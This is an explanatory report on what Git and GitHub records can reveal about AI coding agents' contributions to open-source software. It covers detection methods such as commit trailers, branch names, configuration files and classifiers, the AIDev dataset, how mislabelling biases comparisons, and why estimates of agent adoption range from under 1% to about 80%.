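# Human-AI Collaboration in Open-Source Software: What Repository Data Can and Cannot Show About AI Agents

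## What does a repository record when people and AI agents write software together?

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change under the terms of a licence. Its developers are often volunteers, or employees of different companies, who never meet. They coordinate through tools that keep a public history of each project's changes. Since 2025, AI coding agents, which use a large language model to carry out whole programming tasks, have contributed to this software in large numbers. Their work enters the same history as everyone else's. Researchers study it by extracting data from that history, a method called mining software repositories. The data the tools store limits what researchers can learn about how much agents contribute, how people work with them and what happens to the code afterwards.

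### Commits, pull requests and merges

A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Most open-source projects manage their repositories with Git, a free program that runs on each developer's computer, and publish them on a hosting site, most often GitHub.

A repository's history is made up of commits, each recording one change. According to Git's documentation, a commit contains a snapshot of every file in the project, the identifiers of its parents (the commit or commits just before it), a message, and the names of an author and a committer, each with a time. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. When a volunteer sends in a patch and a core member applies it, the commit credits both. A commit has no required field for the tool that produced the code.

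Developers put anything else they want to record in the commit message. By convention, structured details go at the end as trailers, which are labelled lines that software can easily parse. *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* (Bird, Rigby and colleagues, 2009) describes an early example, the "Signed-off-by" line that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, introduced after a company accused the project of infringing its intellectual property. The trailer that matters most for agents is "Co-authored-by", followed by a name and an email address. GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization* recommends it for crediting several people with one commit, and several agents now add themselves to commits this way. But trailers are plain text, so anyone can add or delete them.

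Developers usually work on a branch, a named line of commits kept separate from the project's main line until the work is ready. On GitHub they then open a pull request, a proposal to add the branch's commits to the project. Other people can discuss it, comment on individual lines, and submit a review that approves the change or asks for more work. GitHub stores the pull request, comments and reviews on its own servers, so someone who copies the repository with Git alone gets only the commits. Bird and colleagues reported being disappointed by how little of the review process they could see in Git's history.

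Accepting a pull request means merging it, and GitHub offers three methods. The default keeps every commit from the branch and adds a merge commit. "Rebase and merge" recreates the commits one by one on the main branch, with new identifiers. "Squash and merge" combines them into a single new commit. This keeps the history tidy, but according to GitHub's documentation, the project loses information about when specific changes were made and who authored them. Since GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019), the combined commit has credited every commit author in the pull request as a co-author, which helps preserve the record of an agent that commits under its own name. An agent named only in a trailer can still disappear from the main branch if the new commit message omits that trailer. GitHub's *New options for controlling the default commit message* (2022) describes a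 setting that makes the pull request's title the default message, and whoever merges can rewrite it. The original commits normally stay visible on the pull request's page, so a researcher who reads only the main branch can miss an agent that is recorded there.

Developers can also change history before anyone else sees it. Git never alters an existing commit, but a developer can replace one. "Amending" creates a new commit with the same parent. No branch then points to the old commit, so Git may eventually delete it. "Rebasing" lets the developer reorder, combine or remove commits across a whole series. Because Git computes each identifier from the commit's contents, including its parents, replacing one commit gives every later commit a new identifier, which *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) calls a "snowball effect". Git logs these changes only on the developer's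 own machine.

*Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) finds that commit counts from the visible history fall 10.82% short of real output. It uses World of Code, an archive that keeps every commit it has fetched from public repositories. The archive still lacks commits that developers replaced before publishing anything.

### Coding agents and code completion

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that has access to tools and runs in a loop to fulfil a goal. The surrounding software, called the harness, sends the model a task description. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to search the files, edit one or run the tests, the harness carries it out, sometimes after asking the developer for permission. The harness then adds the result to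 the conversation and queries the model again, until a reply indicates that the task is complete. Because the agent can run the program and read the error messages, it can correct its own work over many rounds. At the end, it may write a commit or open a pull request with a summary of what it did.

Code completion, the older and narrower technique, proposes the next line or block while the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores it. The first version of GitHub Copilot, from 2021, worked this way. An accepted suggestion looks like any other text in the file. Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether anyone used such a tool, which is why some earlier studies compared code from before Copilot's release with code from after it. Many agents, by contrast, leave visible marks in commit trailers, branch names, account names and configuration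 files.

In spring 2026, Microsoft changed its VS Code editor to add a Copilot co-author trailer to commits by default, even when the developer had used only inline completions. heise's *WTF* reported complaints that the trailer also appeared on commits for which nobody had used Copilot, although in heise's brief test of version 1.118 the default covered only chat and agent use. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*. Copilot trailers on commits from those weeks are therefore weak evidence that an agent worked on them.

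### One change, from prompt to merge

A made-up but typical example shows how much of the work reaches the public record. Ana maintains a small open-source library that reads dates from text files. A user opens an issue (GitHub's term for a public report or request) saying that the library rejects 29 February. Ana starts an agent on her laptop and asks it to fix the bug without changing how other programs call the library.

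Ana's prompt and her condition about other programs are not public, though the issue is. That condition may explain why the eventual fix looks the way it does. At most, a session log on her machine or the agent company's servers holds the exchange. Robbes and colleagues point out that some agents accept an issue as an assignment, in which case the prompt is public because it is the text of the issue.

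The agent's first attempt contains a hand-written list of leap years. Ana reads it, sees that it will fail for any year outside the list, and tells the agent to calculate leap years instead. Nobody has committed anything yet, so the public history contains no sign of the attempt, Ana's reason for rejecting it, or the ten minutes she spent. Bird and colleagues warned in 2009 that the accessible commits may be "success selected". That warning matters more with agents, because producing and discarding a complete attempt now takes very little effort.

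The second attempt works. Ana rewrites one condition, adds a test by hand and has the agent commit the result. The commit lists her as author and committer, with the agent in a trailer. Anyone can see which lines changed, but not which of them Ana wrote. The same commit would result if the agent had written everything, or if Ana had written everything and asked the agent only for the message. The timestamps record when the commit was created, but not when the work began.

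Next the agent opens a pull request and drafts its description. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, while a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the account of whoever started the agent. Ana's name therefore appears on a description she may not have read.

Ben, a second maintainer, asks for another test. Ana pastes his comment into the agent, which writes the test and a polite reply, and Ben approves the change three hours after the pull request opened. GitHub shows the comment, the reply, the new commit and the approval, each with its time, so a researcher can calculate that review took three hours. GitHub doesn't show how long Ben spent reading, which may have been only four minutes, or whether he had an AI tool draft his comment.

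Finally, Ben squashes and merges the pull request. The project uses the pull request's title as the commit message, so the single commit added to the main branch may lack the agent's trailer. GitHub also records that Ben's account performed the merge. The record shows little about who made the decisions. Ana chose the approach when she rejected the list of leap years, but that choice appears nowhere in the record.

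Robbes and colleagues observe that Codex tends to iterate privately before opening a pull request, while Copilot tends to open one and then revise it in public. If Ana had assigned the issue to Copilot, the pull request might have recorded the list of leap years, her objection and the correction. Two agents can therefore look very different in mined data because one of them drafts in public.

### AIDev, the dataset behind much of the research

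Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses a single public dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers. For most of these, it has only basic facts such as the title, description, dates and outcome. It includes reviews, comments, commits and full timelines only for a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests (3.6% of the total) from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. Any study of review that relies on AIDev therefore relies on this subset. The subset also includes 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so Li and colleagues could connect at most about one in seven of its pull requests to a public statement of the problem.

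*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) lists studies based on AIDev that cover nearly every stage of a pull request's life, from the first version of the code to repairs after the merge. These studies share the dataset's limits. AIDev is not a random sample of GitHub, as *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) stresses, because it includes only repositories where an agent was active. It also omits Copilot's inline suggestions and work that developers commit directly without a pull request. The omission of direct commits matters most for Claude Code, whose workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025, according to Robbes and colleagues. The tables that Li and colleagues describe contain only agent pull requests, so researchers have to find their own human pull requests for comparison.

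AIDev ends on 1 August 2025, before the release of the models that developers use at the end of 2026. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which uses a separate collection of 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java repositories, found that agent-supported pull requests became common only from mid-2025, about when AIDev stops. Robbes and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task a model can complete alone doubles every seven months. If that pace held, this length grew nearly fivefold in the sixteen months after the cutoff. AIDev is therefore good evidence about the first half of 2025, but its figures for merge rates or faults do not measure current agents.

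### From a record to a claim

A study using any dataset has to identify which changes agents made, measure an outcome, and compare that outcome with a baseline. How well it does these things determines whether it can only describe the data, show an association, or establish a cause.

Researchers classed 18,375 of the pull requests in the Java collection, or 16%, as agent-supported. This figure is descriptive, so its accuracy depends only on whether they correctly identified which pull requests had agent support. It applies to those 391 repositories, half of which have three stars or fewer.

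They also measured how long pull requests took to merge and found an association with agent support. The median was 0.6 hours for agent-supported pull requests and 9.7 hours for human-authored ones. Merges can be hard to measure, however, because GitHub's labels can mislead. In the early 2010s, almost 40% of all pull requests on the site did not appear as merged even though maintainers had merged them. Most projects there were also personal and inactive, so an unfiltered sample of repositories provided little evidence about collaboration. Robbes and colleagues argue that these older warnings about mining Git and GitHub also apply to agents.

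The gap in merge times does not establish that agents make merging faster, because the human-authored pull requests probably don't show how long the agent-supported changes would have taken without an agent. The median repository in the collection has three people who open pull requests. A developer who works nearly alone may launch an agent and merge its work at once, while a human-authored pull request may come from an outsider who has to wait for a maintainer. The size of the changes does not explain the gap, since the agent-supported ones were larger (a median of 93 changed lines against 52), but the relationship between the person who proposes a change and the person who merges it easily could. To identify the cause, researchers need to compare projects that were alike before one group adopted agents, or run an experiment that assigns the tool at random.

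The human side of the comparison also has a weakness, because it consists of changes in which nobody detected an agent. Ana's squashed commit would be counted as human if it were read from the main branch without its trailer.

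## How can researchers tell that an agent wrote a change?

Researchers separate agent changes from human ones by searching for traces that agents leave in account names, commit messages, author names, branch names and configuration files. Where there are no traces, researchers can use a classifier to guess from the writing or the code. All of these methods miss some agent work and mislabel some human work as agent work, and the errors are large enough to change a study's results.

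Most of the traces are declarations that nobody verifies. Like trailers, Git's author and committer fields accept any name and email address, so a developer can credit an agent that did nothing or omit one that wrote the whole change. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) searches for agents in commits that fix published security flaws, and treats each match as a declaration of agent involvement, not as verified authorship. The account that opens a pull request is better evidence because GitHub requires a login, but it identifies only agents that have their own accounts.

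### Four kinds of trace

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched for four kinds of trace in World of Code, an archive of public commits that indexes more than 180 million repositories from GitHub, GitLab and other hosts. They used snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. To estimate how often a match was correct, they sampled matches from the two later snapshots and labelled 495 by hand. The table shows the share of correct matches, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

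| Trace | Typical agent | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands | 100% (96.0–100) | 100% (96.0–100) |
| Signature in the commit message | Claude Code, Replit | 75.0% (64.5–83.2) | 90.5% (83.0–94.9) |
| Suffix on the author's name | Aider | 78.9% (63.7–88.9) | 86.8% (72.7–94.2) |
| Configuration file | Copilot, Cursor | not measured | 92.0% (81.2–96.8) |

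These percentages measure precision, the share of matches that are correct. They do not measure recall, the share of all agent work that a search finds, because nobody has a complete list of agent work to compare against.

### Accounts, signatures and author names

Searching for commits from an agent's own account almost never picks up a human's commit by accident, but it misses many of the agent's commits. It could also pick up a deliberate forgery, which the people who labelled the sample could have mistaken for an agent's commit too, since they saw the same unverified fields. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. The account search alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Most of the others listed a developer as the author and named Claude only in a trailer or a line such as "Generated with Claude Code".

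False matches do not explain this gap. Even if a quarter of the commits found only through their messages were false matches, the account search would still have found just 4% of the remaining commits. Segal and colleagues saw the same pattern in a much smaller collection. They linked 448 security advisories (public notices about a flaw) to a commit that credited an agent. Commit messages supplied the evidence for 447 of these advisories, while agent accounts supplied it for only four.

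Khosravani and Mockus call their total a lower bound because it leaves out every Claude Code commit that has no trace. According to Robbes and colleagues, Claude Code signs commits by default, but users can turn this off, and some projects use instruction files to forbid the agent from signing. Other agents don't sign at all, and some developers commit agent-written code themselves. Squash merging can also remove a trailer, as it did with Ana's fix.

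The results of a signature search also depend on the exact wording searched for. Khosravani and Mockus first searched the October 2025 snapshot for the phrase "Generated by Replit", which the Replit agent adds to its commits, and found four commits. When they also searched for a second trailer that Replit uses, the count rose to 312,705.

Loose search terms cause false matches. "Codex" appears in the names of unrelated repositories and data fields, so researchers narrowed that search to two exact phrases. Some agents also share their names with people. Segal and colleagues discarded 29 of their 498 candidate advisories because the commit trailer credited a human contributor called Devin, and one Devin accounted for 28 of them. The Copilot trailers that VS Code added by default in spring 2026 also cause false matches.

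A correct match does not show how the developer and the agent divided the work. Khosravani and Mockus judged that 7 of 146 correctly matched signatures (4.8%) belonged to commits that a human had written with the agent as co-author. They classed the rest as mainly the agent's work but recommend describing all matched commits as "agent-touched".

Aider, an open-source agent that runs in a terminal, adds "(aider)" to the developer's name in a commit's author field. In the December 2024 snapshot, a search for this suffix found 25,215 commits by 355 developers, although only four projects contained Aider's configuration file. The search works only on unmodified author names. Researchers often merge the different spellings of a developer's name into one identity, which erases the suffix if they do it before searching.

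Searching by author name can also mistake people for agents. A search for authors displayed as "Claude" correctly identified the agent in none of eight sampled matches from one snapshot and four of eight from the next, because many of these authors were people named Claude.

### Branch names and labels

Several agents start branch names with their own name, as OpenAI's Codex does in "codex/fix-leap-years", and some label their pull requests. When Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025, they found about 2.1 million matches for the "codex/" prefix and only 305 for Codex's address in commits. A study that relies on signatures and ignores branch names can therefore miss much of Codex's work. But anyone can give a branch any name, so the prefix alone is weak evidence.

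Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, did not accept a branch name alone as evidence that an agent wrote a pull request. They started with 4,563,819 pull requests that a broad search had provisionally assigned to agents, and kept only those with stronger evidence, such as a signature in the description or an account that the agent's vendor controls. This excluded 1,733,535 pull requests (38.0%), and for 96.9% of these the branch name was the only clue. Without a hand-labelled sample of the excluded pull requests, researchers can't tell how many were real agent work and how many were false matches.

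Their search also found a rarer problem, in which agents quote each other's trailers. This was the usual reason a record matched more than one agent, but it affected only 98 of about 4.1 million review records.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that the AIDev dataset identifies agents from branch prefixes, bot account names and co-author lines. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) shows that the evidence differs by agent. Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so their labels don't depend on anything in the text. All 458 Claude Code pull requests in the subset of popular repositories carry Claude's co-author line, because AIDev has no other way to find them. Its Claude Code data therefore covers only developers who left that line switched on, and they may work differently from those who turned it off.

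### Configuration files

Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or .cursorrules for Cursor, an AI code editor. These files have standard names, so researchers can find them easily, and for some agents they are almost the only trace. In the December 2024 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot's instruction file in 92,276 projects, but found traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

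A configuration file shows that someone prepared the project for an agent, but not which changes the agent made, or whether it made any. In April 2026, 21,078 projects had a Claude configuration file, and 13,407 of them (63.6%) also had at least one commit with Claude's account or signature. Contributors to the others may have used Claude without its account or signature, or not used it at all. Robbes and colleagues found a similar gap across agents. More than 40% of the projects with some trace of an agent had none in their commits. Configuration files are therefore more useful for dating when a project was set up for an agent than for separating agent changes from human ones.

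File searches also miss some agent use. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with agent instruction or configuration files keep all of them out of the shared history by listing them in .gitignore, a file that tells Git what to leave out. Some developers store the files in a separate repository. Searches can return false matches when a filename has more than one use. Aider's users often call their instruction file CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects use that name for coding rules meant for people, so Robbes and colleagues dropped it from their list.

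### Pull requests and commits show different agents

The agents researchers find also depend on where they search. Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev's pull requests with their own commit counts from the October 2025 snapshot.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
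| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The two columns count different things over different periods, so small differences between them mean little. But the contrast between Codex and Claude Code is too large for these mismatches to explain. Codex has by far the most pull requests but almost no identifiable commits, while Claude Code has the fewest pull requests but a very large number of commits.

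The comparison of repositories is fairer for Claude Code, because Khosravani and Mockus restricted it to AIDev's period. Their commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, while AIDev, which relies on pull requests, found it in 1,915. A study based on pull requests would miss 79% of the repositories that the commit search found. For Codex, the commit search missed nearly all of the repositories in AIDev, recovering 37 of 84,704. Devin can be identified through both commits and pull requests, and 3,657 of its repositories appeared in both searches.

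Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how people use the agents. They argue that Claude Code usually commits directly, while work by Codex and Cursor arrives through squash-merged pull requests that erase the agent's name. This is plausible, but the search rules also contribute. Khosravani and Mockus searched for the name suffix "[cursor]", which Cursor does not appear to use. Their count of zero Cursor commits is almost certainly wrong. Robbes and colleagues found about 40,700 matches for the Cursor agent's address in commits on GitHub in October 2025, and Ghaleb reports that 92.5% of AIDev's Cursor pull requests carry the agent's committer identity.

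The type of work agents appear to do also depends on the dataset. In AIDev, 43.0% of agent pull requests add features, compared with 29.4% of human ones, which suggests that agents are used more for building new things. The commit data suggests more maintenance. Bug-fixing words appear in the messages of 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects, and OpenHands and Aider show a similar pattern.

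Most agents show up mainly in one kind of record, so these contrasts could reflect differences between the agents. Devin appears in both, which allows a partial test. Khosravani and Mockus applied one classifier to its pull request titles and its direct commits. Of the pull requests with a recognisable type, 45% added features and 27% fixed bugs, compared with 21% and 46% of the commits. They conclude that the split comes mainly from how people deploy an agent.

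There are good reasons to be cautious about this comparison. The pull requests date from before August 2025 and the commits from December 2025 to April 2026, and the two samples come from different sets of repositories. The units also differ, since one pull request that adds a feature may contain several commits that fix mistakes made along the way. The data do support the narrower conclusion that a study of pull requests and a study of commits can describe the same agent's work very differently.

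### Why detection rules go out of date

Researchers can see only some agent activity, and the visible part differs from agent to agent. Robbes and colleagues call this problem "partial observability". It is made worse by the number of agents, about three dozen by October 2025, which use different account names, trailers and files. Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot made up more than 80% of adoption, so a study can cover most use with a few sets of detection rules, but its results may not apply to less widely used agents.

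Detection rules also go out of date. AGENTS.md began as the instruction file for Codex, but other agents have since adopted it as a shared standard, so its presence now shows only that a project has prepared for some agent. Cursor moved its instructions from a single .cursorrules file to a directory called .cursor. The agent in the code editor Zed reads files written for other agents. Khosravani and Mockus found no Claude configuration files in a December 2024 snapshot but found them in 21,078 projects in April 2026, so a list of rules from the earlier date would have missed all of those projects. Robbes and colleagues started a public list of detection rules that records when each one is valid.

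Even when researchers identify the agent correctly, they often don't know which language model it used. Copilot lets users choose between models from several companies, and its traces don't include the choice. Some Aider commits include the model's name, and an agent made by a model company probably uses that company's models. When the model is unknown, a study that pools a year of commits may combine models of very different ability under one agent's name.

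### Classifiers that read the code or the text

A classifier can look for agent work that leaves no trace. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) built one for Python functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. Most of their human-written examples came from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed, and they added others from later test collections to cover newer styles. To produce the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Both versions did the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in how people and models write code. They trained the classifier by fine-tuning GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code.

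On examples that it had not seen in training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.964. This means that, given one AI function and one human function at random, it assigns the higher AI score to the right one about 96% of the time. It would still make many mistakes across millions of functions, so Daniotti and colleagues correct the total. Let *y* be the true share of AI functions, *t* the share of AI functions that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of human functions that it flags by mistake. The share of all functions that it flags, *d*, is then

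*d* = *t* × *y* + *f* × (1 − *y*), which gives *y* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 34% of a large collection, the estimated AI share is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%. This corrects the overall share but doesn't show which individual labels are wrong.

The estimate also depends on the test's error rates holding for real code. The AI examples in the test came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, each working from a short description. A current agent uses a newer model and reads the surrounding code before it writes, and a developer may edit the result. These differences would probably make AI code harder to detect, so the estimate would be too low. If people have started to write more like AI models, more human code would be mistaken for AI code, which would push the estimate up.

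The latest version, *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US. Unlike searches for agent traces, the method can detect accepted completions and code pasted from a chatbot. However, it cannot measure how much of the AI code came from agents, because it does not distinguish between these sources. It also misses small edits, because Daniotti and colleagues kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines.

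Ghaleb found that the text around a change identified agents better than the code did. The study used 33,580 agent pull requests and 6,618 human ones from the AIDev dataset, with trailers, tool links and agents' names removed. It measured accuracy with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. When distinguishing between five agents, a classifier scored 0.89 using descriptions and commit messages and 0.59 using code alone. When distinguishing AI pull requests from human ones, it scored 0.85 using only the title and description and 0.65 using code alone.

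The weak result for code comes from a very different test than the high AUC that Daniotti and colleagues report. They fine-tuned their model on whole functions in matched pairs. Ghaleb used general-purpose models, without fine-tuning, on the first 4,000 characters of added code in real pull requests. The gap between the results is a reason to doubt that accuracy on matched pairs carries over to everyday changes.

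Agents have recognisable writing habits. Copilot starts 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and Codex writes very short commit messages, with a median of 35 characters. But a classifier meant to detect these habits can end up detecting an agent's signature instead. For example, 84% of Devin's commit messages had more than one line, but only 28% did after Ghaleb removed the signature trailers, which made up most of the extra lines.

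An earlier study of the same agent pull requests, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), reports an F1 score of 97.2% for identifying agents and lists multi-line commits as Codex's distinctive feature. Ghaleb found that Codex rarely makes such commits, and points out that a feature can identify an agent because the agent rarely shows it.

The classifier also performs poorly on less common agents, despite its high average scores. For Claude Code, the F1 score was 0.72 with all the markers and 0.45 without them. Agents that the classifier had never seen were even harder. It could separate them from known agents with an AUC of 0.84, which Ghaleb considers good enough to flag a pull request for closer inspection but not to decide who wrote it. A developer can also tell an agent to write in a plain, human-like style.

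### How many labels are wrong?

Rahman and colleagues, who study how long agent code survives, checked AIDev's labels by hand. One of them read 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents and judged who had made the substantive code changes, ignoring trivial edits such as renaming. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of the pull requests, including 21.8% in which a human had made some too. Another 6.2% were human work, none of it labelled as Devin's, and the remaining 4.9% were unclear. AIDev's agent labels are therefore mostly right, although the pull requests often contain substantive human changes as well.

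Checking agent labels cannot reveal agent work that AIDev missed, so Rahman and colleagues also examined 200 pull requests from their human baseline. They estimate that 5.5% show signs that an AI tool wrote the code or the description (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%). A further 21.0% came from older automation, mostly bots that update dependencies. These bots contributed very few lines, so they hardly affected the survival results, but they could matter more in a study that counts pull requests.

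Ghaleb reached a similar figure by searching the 6,618 human pull requests that AIDev now includes for comparison. Of these, 334 (5.0%) had explicit signs of AI authorship, such as an agent's trailer or a link to a session. Both checks can find only AI use that left a sign, so their agreement doesn't rule out a higher share. Ghaleb's classifier, which did not use the explicit markers, rated 10.5% of the human pull requests as more likely AI than human. It probably flagged some human work by mistake and missed some AI-written changes, so the real share of AI work in the human group remains unknown.

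### What wrong labels do to a comparison

Wrong labels make the two groups more alike. Suppose a study compares the share of changes that later need a fix. Let *A* be the true share for agent changes and *H* the true share for human changes. If a fraction *m* of the agent group is really human work, the study measures (1 − *m*)*A* + *mH* for that group. If a fraction *c* of the human group is really agent work, it measures *cA* + (1 − *c*)*H* for that one. Subtracting the second from the first gives

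observed difference = true difference × (1 − *m* − *c*).

The audit figures, *m* = 0.062 and *c* = 0.055, give a multiplier of 0.883, so a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.8 points. If the pull requests that the audit classed as unclear were also human work, the multiplier would be 0.834, and the same difference would appear as 8.3 points.

Hidden agent work could shrink the observed difference much more. If it made up 40% of the human group, a hypothetical figure, the multiplier would fall to 0.538 and the same difference would appear as 5.4 points. A small study might then find no significant difference. To correct for this, researchers could divide the observed difference by the multiplier, but they would need to know *c*, and the audits give only a minimum for it. Researchers can instead report how the result changes over a range of values of *c*.

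The formula applies to averages and percentages, and it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that mislabelled changes are typical of the group they truly belong to. Suppose that 20% of the labelled agent changes and 10% of the truly human ones need a fix. Suppose also that 40% of the human group is hidden agent work by careful developers, and only 4% of those changes need a fix. The human group's rate is then 7.6%, and the observed difference is 12.4 points. The wrong labels exaggerate the difference here because the hidden agent changes are unusually good.

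## How much open-source work do agents do, and why do the estimates disagree?

Estimates of how much agents and other AI tools contributed in 2026 range from under 1% to about 80%. They measure different things in different places, and all but the highest depend on traces that developers can remove.

*Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, gives the lowest estimate. It counts commits that name an AI tool in fifteen widely used projects. A wider scan looks for similar markers in 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the packages (reusable pieces of software) that other programs depend on most. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counts pull requests in a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) counts projects with any trace of an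 agent. GitHub's annual report on activity across its platform, *Octoverse* (2026), gives the highest figure based on traces. The last row of the table is one maintainer's impression of a single project.

| Share | Unit | Sample | Evidence of AI use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Commits | 15 widely used projects | Agent as author, or AI tool as co-author | January–June 2026 |
| 4.13% | Commits | 5,682 critical repositories | The same, plus two other kinds of marker | January–June 2026 |
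| 10% | Pull requests | 1 million critical repositories | Agent as co-author | May 2026 |
| 22.20–28.66% | Projects | 128,018 GitHub projects | Agent files or traces in commits | 21 February 2026 |
| Over 40% | Pull requests | GitHub, probably including private repositories | First draft by a detectable agent | September 2026 |
| About 80% | Pull requests received | One library | The maintainer's judgement | November 2026 |

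### Two counts of commits

RedMonk chose five small, five medium and five large projects, judging size by the number of contributors, and favoured projects written in C. Of about 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026, only dozens had a marker of AI use. RedMonk argues that this count can only be too low, because developers can pass off AI code as their own. That is nearly right, although false matches, such as a human co-author called Devin, can also push a count up.

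The wider scan found markers on 4.13% of commits in the same six months. It covered different repositories and also searched for "Assisted-By" trailers that name an AI tool and for the signature lines that particular tools add. Applying both sets of search rules to both samples shows how much each difference affects the estimate.

| Sample | Agent author or AI co-author only | All four kinds of marker |
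|---|---|---|
| The fifteen projects (17,323 commits) | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| The critical repositories (308,354 commits) | 3.57% | 4.13% |

Most of the gap between the two headline figures comes from the choice of projects. Changing the sample adds about three percentage points, while changing the search rules adds about half a point. But the starting figure is so low that the extra markers nearly double the share in the fifteen projects. Their effect can be even larger within a single project. In go-git, a library for working with Git repositories, 269 of 731 commits have a marker, and the narrower rules find only 12 of them.

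The result also depends on which commits are counted. The figures in the table leave out merge commits, which join two lines of history and usually contain no new work. If merges are included, the same 94 matches in the fifteen projects are 0.40% of commits instead of 0.54%.

Many of the critical repositories are smaller, newer and run by companies, and such projects may be quicker to adopt agents or more willing to declare them. Project rules may also contribute to the gap. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* surveys 86 organisations and finds that complete bans on AI contributions cluster in lower-level system projects, where reviewers have the least time. Such projects are often written in C, the language that RedMonk's commit count favours. A low count there could mean that contributors use little AI or don't admit to using it.

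### Commits or projects?

The estimate by Robbes and colleagues is much higher partly because one trace is enough for a whole project to count. In February 2026, 12.08% of their 128,018 projects contained an agent's instruction or configuration files. They report traces in the commits of a further 11.51%, which appears to mean 11.51% of the projects without such files. On that reading, the total is

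12.08% + 11.51% × (100% − 12.08%) = 22.20%,

which matches their lower estimate. A project with one Claude Code commit among thousands counts the same as a project that agents wrote from the start.

The critical repositories show how large this effect can be. In the year to 29 July 2026, 2.93% of their commits (17,279 of 589,798) had a marker, while 19.4% of the repositories with any commits (687 of 3,533) had at least one marked commit. The second percentage is more than six times the first, although both come from the same data and search rules.

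The unit explains only part of the difference. Another 125 of the critical repositories have an instruction file but no marked commit. Including them gives 812 repositories with some visible trace, or 14.3% of all 5,682. Robbes and colleagues estimate adoption across their projects at 31.63% to 38.23% by the end of May 2026. The two searches used different lists of traces, so the comparison is rough, but visible agent use seems less common in critical packages than in GitHub projects generally. Age may be one reason, since Robbes and colleagues found more adoption among younger projects, and a package usually needs years to gain many dependents.

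Their estimates also grew quickly. An earlier version of the study by Robbes and colleagues put adoption at 15.85% to 22.60% at the end of October 2025, and the lower estimate doubled over the next seven months. Growth in the number of projects with a trace of agent use doesn't show how intensively those projects use agents. An old agent commit normally stays in a project's history, so the count can keep rising even if developers try an agent once and stop.

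### What GitHub's 40% includes

Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started 17% of GitHub's pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. A pull request counts if a detectable agent wrote its first draft, even if a person then rewrote most of it, so the figure does not mean that agents wrote 40% of the code. GitHub calls it a floor because it leaves out agents that GitHub cannot detect.

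The 40% figure is also not an estimate for open source. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026) reports that the Octoverse's activity totals generally include public and private repositories. It is describing the totals, not the 40% share specifically, but the size of the numbers suggests that the share includes private repositories too.

GitHub counted 110 million agent-started pull requests in September. Amplifying, which tracks agents by their publicly visible signs, gives daily averages for six agents between May and August 2026 that add up to about 138,000 pull requests a day, or roughly 4 million a month. GitHub's September figure is more than 25 times as high, and even its March figure, about 18 million, is more than four times as high. GitHub may detect agents that outsiders can't, and Amplifying estimates some of its numbers, including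 those for Claude Code and Codex. But the gap is so large that the most likely explanation is that most of the 110 million were in private repositories.

AI World's 10% estimate is therefore a better guide to established open-source projects, though it is from May, before much of the growth that GitHub reports. It also counts only pull requests that list an agent as co-author.

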